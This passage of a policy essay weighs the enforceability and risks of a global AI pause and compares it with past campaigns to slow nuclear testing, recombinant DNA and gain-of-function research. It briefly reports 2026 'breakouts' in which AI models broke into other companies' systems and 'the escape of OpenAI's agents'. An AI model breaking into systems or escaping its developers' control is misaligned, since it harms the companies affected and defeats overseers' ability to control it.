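Some campaigners want a permanent ban. Casar wrote in November, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026), and his bill with Sanders would make the ban permanent. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

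A reader who answered Bostrom's paper online argued that no realistic worldwide pause would have a fixed length. It would end when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. The reader accepts much of Barnett's description but denies that it is a problem. Under such a pause, any large country that opposed resuming would have something close to a veto.

Lawmakers could make a pause expire unless they vote to renew it, so its supporters would have to keep making their case. They could also choose measures they can loosen gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends measures that officials can adjust as evidence changes, including a tax on the use of very capable AI to slow job losses. Officials may find it easier to lower a tax than to lift a ban, because they can raise the tax again if something goes wrong.

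### Are data centres like nuclear material?

Barnett argued that a worldwide pause would be hard to enforce because any country that broke it might become enormously rich. He noted that governments can't even stop one another from becoming tax havens, where the rewards are far smaller. He concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, though he called this uncertain. He also feared that the distrust and corruption created under such a state would outlast the pause.

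The reader who answered Bostrom argued that the world already controls nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise says that efforts on the necessary scale have many precedents when political will is strong enough.

The comparison holds up well for today's frontier models. Training one takes a huge building full of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city might use, so inspectors can find the site about as easily as a uranium enrichment plant. The chips themselves might also help with verification. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes national and international limits verified by security features in the hardware.

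The comparison with uranium gets weaker with time, because a dangerous model becomes cheaper to train each year while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays the same. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train on the day a pause begins. Each year, chips give 49 percent more performance per dollar and better methods cut the necessary compute to a third, as Scher and colleagues estimate.

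| Years into the pause | Cost if chips and methods both improve | Cost if only chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 | $11 million | $300 million |
| 5 | $560,000 | $136 million |

After five years in the middle column, inspectors would have to find projects that a small company could afford. Bostrom mentions a more extreme version, in which the pause holds until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern them any longer. AI is also easier to spread than plutonium, because anyone who gets hold of a trained model's file can copy it.

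The same reader replied that a successful pause would stop progress in chips and algorithms too. If it did, the cost in the example would stay near $1 billion, and the nuclear comparison would hold for much longer. But Barnett pointed out that better algorithms often come from small experiments and published ideas, so policing research could mean suppressing what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

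Scher and colleagues estimate that only some tens of thousands of people can advance the field, which makes this less alarming. Interviewing those specialists would be intrusive, but far less so than watching everyone. However, if existing AI models helped less skilled people do the same research, inspectors would have more people to interview.

The risk that a pause leads to tyranny therefore depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. Inspecting large data centres may be enough to enforce a pause of a year or two. A ten-year pause would need controls on research or chip production, and one lasting several decades might need the kind of surveillance that Barnett feared. AI itself could make that surveillance much cheaper, as Leicht's account of a lockdown suggests, which would make a long pause easier for a state to maintain and to abuse.

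Barnett was willing to accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of that, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand and follow ordinary human morality. The breakouts of 2026 weaken that reason, because models that understood what people wanted still broke into other companies' systems, but the breakouts don't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

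### Military control without a pause

Advocates of a pause argue that an uncontrolled race would end in military control anyway, and the events of 2026 support them. No pause was in force when the White House restricted Mythos, shut down Fable or prepared to bring Anthropic's models into its agencies, or when the Pentagon signed its agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Leicht, who opposes a pause, expects the government to take more control as models get more dangerous.

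Further progress also gives governments more reason for secrecy. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing the weights of American models, which would give it fuller access to them than the US government has. He wants Congress to make companies prevent such theft before they train more powerful models. Better security would make theft harder, but it could also lead the labs to work more closely with intelligence agencies and become less open to outside researchers.

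A pause would not necessarily prevent military control, since officials could still take over the models that exist. But they would have weaker tools than if the race had continued, and the lasting lockdown that Leicht describes depends on a government using the most advanced AI to police everyone else's AI. A pause would probably reduce the danger of such a lockdown if it stopped military projects as well as civilian ones.

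An exemption for national security would reverse this. The state would keep improving its models while companies paused, and after a few years nobody outside the government would have comparable AI or know how well the government controlled its own. This version of a pause is the most likely to produce the military control that many supporters of a pause fear.

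## What happened after earlier campaigns to slow a technology

The dangers described so far, from a sudden catch-up to a military exemption, are mostly predictions. Campaigners have tried to slow other technologies, and historians and official records document how governments and opponents responded. Whether a campaign strengthened what it opposed is always a judgment, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

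### The nuclear test ban, 1963

In the 1950s, open-air nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and campaigners asked for an end to all testing. They first got a moratorium. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for one year, but the moratorium lasted almost three, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

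The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* shows a rush of nuclear tests before the moratorium and a burst after it. The three nuclear powers carried out 116 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as in any earlier year, and all three hurried through last tests in September and October. Only 3 tests took place in the next two years, all of them French, followed by 249 in 1961 and 1962. Although this looks like the overhang that critics of an AI pause fear, the burst didn't make up for the tests that the moratorium had prevented. There were an average of 63 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, compared with 86 in the two years before.

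Talks on a complete nuclear test ban failed over inspections. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit Soviet sites where a tremor might have been an underground test. They lowered their demand from 20 visits a year to between 8 and 10, and President Kennedy would have accepted 5 or 6, but Khrushchev offered only 2 or 3. The dispute arose partly because the US Air Force had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union has, which made tests seem harder to identify than they were. Secrecy hid the error for years.

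The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The strongest American opponents were the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, who could have sunk the treaty in the Senate. Instead they named a price. The Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* reproduces the four safeguards they asked for:

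- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep scientists;
- the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

According to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2009), Kennedy promised these safeguards in a letter to Senate leaders, which won over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. A Department of Defense record shows that the Joint Chiefs still cited the safeguards in 1977 to defend aggressive underground testing.

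| Nuclear tests | 1945–1962 | 1963 | From 1964 | Five years before (1958–1962) | Five years after (1964–1968) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 47 | 683 | 183 | 229 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 0 | 494 | 172 | 75 |
| All countries | 550 | 50 | 1,456 | 368 | 337 |

About 70 percent of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty year, but that period is much longer than the one before it. In the five-year columns, which are a fairer comparison, American testing rose by a quarter and Soviet testing fell by more than half, although the earlier five years include the moratorium.

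Burr and Montford judge that the 1963 test ban treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons, because it made underground testing routine. Medalia quotes a defence official who said in 1971 that without the tests since 1963, the newest American missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. But underground tests were legal before the treaty, and the United States had resumed them in 1961. Without a treaty, the armed forces would have tested both underground and in the open air. The Joint Chiefs listed what they were giving up, including any chance of overtaking the Soviet Union in very large weapons. So the treaty probably left the weapons programmes somewhat weaker than unlimited testing would have, though the safeguards made up part of the difference.

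It also achieved much of what people had joined the campaign for. The three signatories stopped testing in the open air, and exposure to fallout fell towards natural levels, according to Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years*. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until the mid-1970s and China until 1980.

### The nuclear freeze, 1980 to 1984

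In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal became far more popular than any proposed AI pause has been so far. Nearly a million people marched for it in New York in June 1982, and nine of the ten states that held referendums on it that year voted yes. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favour and 20 percent against.

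Congress enacted almost nothing that the nuclear freeze campaign wanted. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. It passed one in May 1983, but that resolution was non-binding and let the American and Soviet governments decide "when and how" to freeze. The Senate rejected it later that year. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* points out that Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, a week after the 1983 House vote. Politicians could support both the freeze and the missile because the resolution did not commit them to any action.

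President Reagan's administration set up a group of officials from several departments to counter the campaign. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to start it, a claim that the FBI's findings contradicted. Other officials preferred to use the movement's appeal. Maar quotes a White House aide who argued that the administration wouldn't win over any significant part of the movement without adopting "freeze language".

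Historians disagree about what this contest produced. On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began debating its second freeze resolution, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. In *The SDI*, Santese (2023) sees the speech as part of a "peace offensive" against the movement, because Reagan spoke of making nuclear weapons obsolete and freeing the world from the threat of nuclear war. Santese also cites the historian Frances FitzGerald, who thinks domestic politics explains SDI better than Soviet missiles do. The physicist Edward Teller had written to Reagan in July 1982 that missile defence would be "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters.

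Others trace SDI to Reagan himself. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018) dates his interest in missile defence to a 1967 visit to Teller's laboratory. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* attributes it to his abhorrence of nuclear weapons and his sense of mission. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* describes how a White House official and the head of the navy, who shared his moral distaste for nuclear weapons, brought the idea to him through the Joint Chiefs in February 1983.

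These accounts are compatible. Reagan already liked the idea, and the freeze gave him a reason to announce it that spring and to present it as he did. Teller's letter shows that Reagan had heard the political argument, but not that it persuaded him. He also had another problem in Congress, where the House had voted 245 to 176 to deny production money for the MX, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the freeze affected SDI's timing and presentation, but only weak evidence that it caused the programme.

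The campaign's effect on arms control is just as disputed. Wittner credits it with changing Reagan's mind. In April 1982, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. President Bush took the opposite view in 1992, saying that his side hadn't listened to "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that strength had worked. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner replies that former Soviet leaders denied being overawed by American power.

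Santese's evidence supports part of Wittner's case. White House officials discussed how to calm the public, and soon afterwards Reagan proposed cutting long-range missiles, before finishing the build-up he thought should come first. But the large agreements came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in 1985. Wittner says Gorbachev, too, had learned from the peace movement, though he also had a failing economy to rescue.

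The arms build-up was under way before the nuclear freeze campaign became a mass movement, so the campaign didn't cause it. The best candidate for a backfire is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory, Reagan refused, and they left without agreeing on very deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals. If the freeze campaign helped bring about SDI, it also helped prevent that agreement. The two leaders still signed a treaty the next year that abolished a whole class of missiles, and nobody ever built the shield Reagan had described.

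The nuclear freeze campaign was popular, but it still became a party cause. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who by then said he wanted the same thing as the protesters. Daniel Kokotajlo suspects AI companies of a similar tactic.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that they might make a common gut bacterium carry cancer genes or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until experts had assessed the risks. They also asked for an international conference early the next year. As far as anyone knows, researchers did postpone the experiments.

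About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the danger. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They thought some experiments were too dangerous to do. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines, including a list of banned experiments, for the research it funded.

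The scientists had critics on both sides. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided the fears were exaggerated. Environmental groups and some biologists thought the guidelines were too weak. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months while a panel of residents studied them, then allowed them under a local law. In 1977, members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the research, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

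The technology grew stronger. Genentech, the first major company to use it, opened in April 1976, before the NIH issued its guidelines. Its scientists helped make human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years, as experience suggested the early fears had been too great.

Berg and his colleagues wanted the research to continue safely, so none of this was a backfire. People who wanted much stricter limits have more reason to complain, because the scientists kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes largely off the Asilomar agenda, and by regulating themselves they helped persuade Congress that it didn't need to act. AI companies that write their own safety rules could likewise help persuade lawmakers that a stronger law isn't needed.

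### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The disputed experiments make a virus more dangerous or more contagious. In 2011 a Dutch and an American laboratory altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, a group of scientists asked for a halt to experiments that might create a virus that could cause a pandemic.

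On 17 October 2014, the White House responded by stopping new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. Opponents said the definition was too broad and would block ordinary work on vaccines and surveillance, and they largely succeeded in narrowing it. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and the NIH exempted 10 of them over the next three years.

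The pause didn't cover privately funded research, or foreign research without American money. The NIH's reading of the pause's definition also left out some research that the agency itself funded. In 2016 it decided that the pause didn't cover experiments with altered bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which it funded through an American nonprofit, provided that the researchers stopped if a virus grew much faster than its parent. In 2021 the NIH said that the nonprofit had failed to report promptly a later experiment in which an altered virus made mice sicker. According to the NIH, the viruses in that project were too distantly related to the one that causes covid-19 to have been its source, so the episode doesn't show that the pause contributed to the pandemic.

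In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a panel that would review proposals to create or enhance potential pandemic viruses before the health department funded them. By 2019 the department had approved new work by both laboratories that had started the dispute. Critics complained that the panel saw very few projects and deliberated in private. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and a stricter policy to replace the old one.

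The pause does not appear to have made this research stronger. It delayed roughly half the affected projects by up to three years, while the rest continued. It is difficult to tell whether the pause moved any work abroad, because foreign laboratories had their own reasons to do such research. The pause was more weak than harmful, and the government was attempting another pause less than eight years after it ended.

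### The AI pause letter, 2023

No lab carried out the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute's letter requested, and no government imposed the moratorium that its signers wanted if the labs refused. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, so a six-month halt might not have delayed it much. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model.

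*Pause For Thought* reports that when the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on pausing AI later that year, it couldn't find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter requesting one. They had treated the request as a compromise between positions they cared about more.

Opponents mostly ignored the pause letter or argued against it. Andreessen published his essay on Baptists and bootleggers in June 2023, but the industry didn't set up its large political fund until two years later. The AI race had already sped up before the letter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, in January 2023. Musk signed the letter and then launched xAI, which he would very probably have done anyway.

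The letter's effects are hard to separate from those of ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 only eight days before the date on the letter. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The letter may have contributed to that rise, but millions of people also first used a chatbot in those months, and no survey separates the two effects.

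In April 2023, the members of the European Parliament negotiating the EU's AI Act published a reply to the AI pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they called for a world summit on AI. This reply is the clearest documented effect of the letter. The letter's influence on the act itself is less certain, because EU governments had already added rules for general-purpose AI to their draft in December 2022.

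Britain announced a summit in June and held it at Bletchley Park in November, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. By June, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and all three had signed a one-sentence statement that AI might cause human extinction. Sunak responded publicly to the statement. The pause letter may have made it easier for them to sign the milder statement, as the theory of radical flanks predicts, but the statement had its own organisers and is the more direct cause of the summit.

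The British AI Safety Institute began as a government taskforce to help Britain build large AI models. Ministers announced it on 13 March 2023, before GPT-4 or the letter came out. It turned to safety after June under the investor Ian Hogarth, who in April had published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". So the argument for slowing down probably influenced the institute's work, even though the letter didn't create it. The United States announced its own institute at the time of the summit. Yoshua Bengio, one of the letter's most prominent signers, went on to lead the international scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

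Later laws adopted milder measures than a pause. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, and California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety plans. Neither limits how capable a model may be. The summits that followed Bletchley moved away from safety. By mid-2025, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name.

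The calls of 2026 have more immediate causes than a letter from 2023. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) connects them to the escape of OpenAI's agents and to warnings from researchers inside the labs. It also notes that the heads of the labs said in September that none of them can slow down alone. The 2023 letter addressed this problem by asking all labs to stop together. It may have made the idea familiar, but Amodei, who wrote the most influential of the new proposals, still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense.

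### Why the results differed

The table treats the test moratorium and the test ban treaty separately, because they ended so differently.

| Case | Who had to stop | Ease of checking | Commercial value then | Agreed end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Three governments | Hard underground | Almost none | One year at first, then open | Held almost three years, then a burst of tests |
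| Test ban treaty, 1963 | The same three, later over 100 | Easy for the tests it banned | Almost none | None | Ended the signatories' open-air tests |
| Nuclear freeze | Two governments | Disputed | Large for arms makers | None | Never enacted |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Many laboratories | Hard, but the field was small | Little yet | A conference within months | Work resumed under guidelines |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Researchers with US funding | Easy through grants | Little | A new policy, without a date | Partial halt, then reviews |
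| AI letter, 2023 | Several companies | Hard | Very large | Six months | Nobody paused |

Commercial value fits the outcomes of these campaigns best. Every pause that took hold stopped work that was not yet earning anyone much money. Biologists could postpone their experiments in 1974 because they stood to lose mainly time. By 1980, when Genentech sold shares to the public, the same request would have put investors' money at risk. This is a difficulty for people who want to hold off on a pause until just before AI becomes dangerous, since the companies will have more to lose by then.

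The number of participants does not by itself determine whether they will agree to slow a technology. Two governments could not agree on a freeze, while laboratories in many countries all observed the DNA moratorium. The biologists depended on a few funders and journals and on one another's good opinion, and in 2014 one government could stop projects by withholding grants. AI companies raise their own money and often keep their research secret. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to a common funder, because a few companies make them and governments already control their export.

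Each restriction left out activities that were hard to check. The negotiators of 1963 banned the nuclear tests they could detect and allowed the rest, and testing continued underground for three more decades, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* observes. In 2014 the White House restricted the research it funded and could only ask others to stop. A compromise on AI would probably cover very large training runs, which inspectors can find, and leave out algorithm research and the private use of unreleased models. It would therefore miss the main concern of campaigners who most fear automated AI research.

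An agreed end to their pause helped the biologists because they knew a conference would decide what came next. The AI letter also proposed an end, asking for only six months, but that was not enough for it to succeed. None of the pauses discussed here that took effect became permanent by accident. In the debate that *Pause For Thought* summarises, Matthew Barnett cites the ban on open-air nuclear tests as a temporary moratorium that became permanent, but the 1963 treaty had no time limit from the start, and the moratorium that was meant to be temporary collapsed.

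Six cases are too few to show which feature mattered, especially since several features occur together, and these famous cases may not be typical. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older ways of controlling powerful people and dangerous technologies, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. But they chose mechanisms that had survived, so their list can't show how many single rules never developed into a lasting mechanism. Even after a successful first rule, the next one can take a long time. Countries began signing a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1996, thirty-three years after the partial ban, and it still has not come into force.
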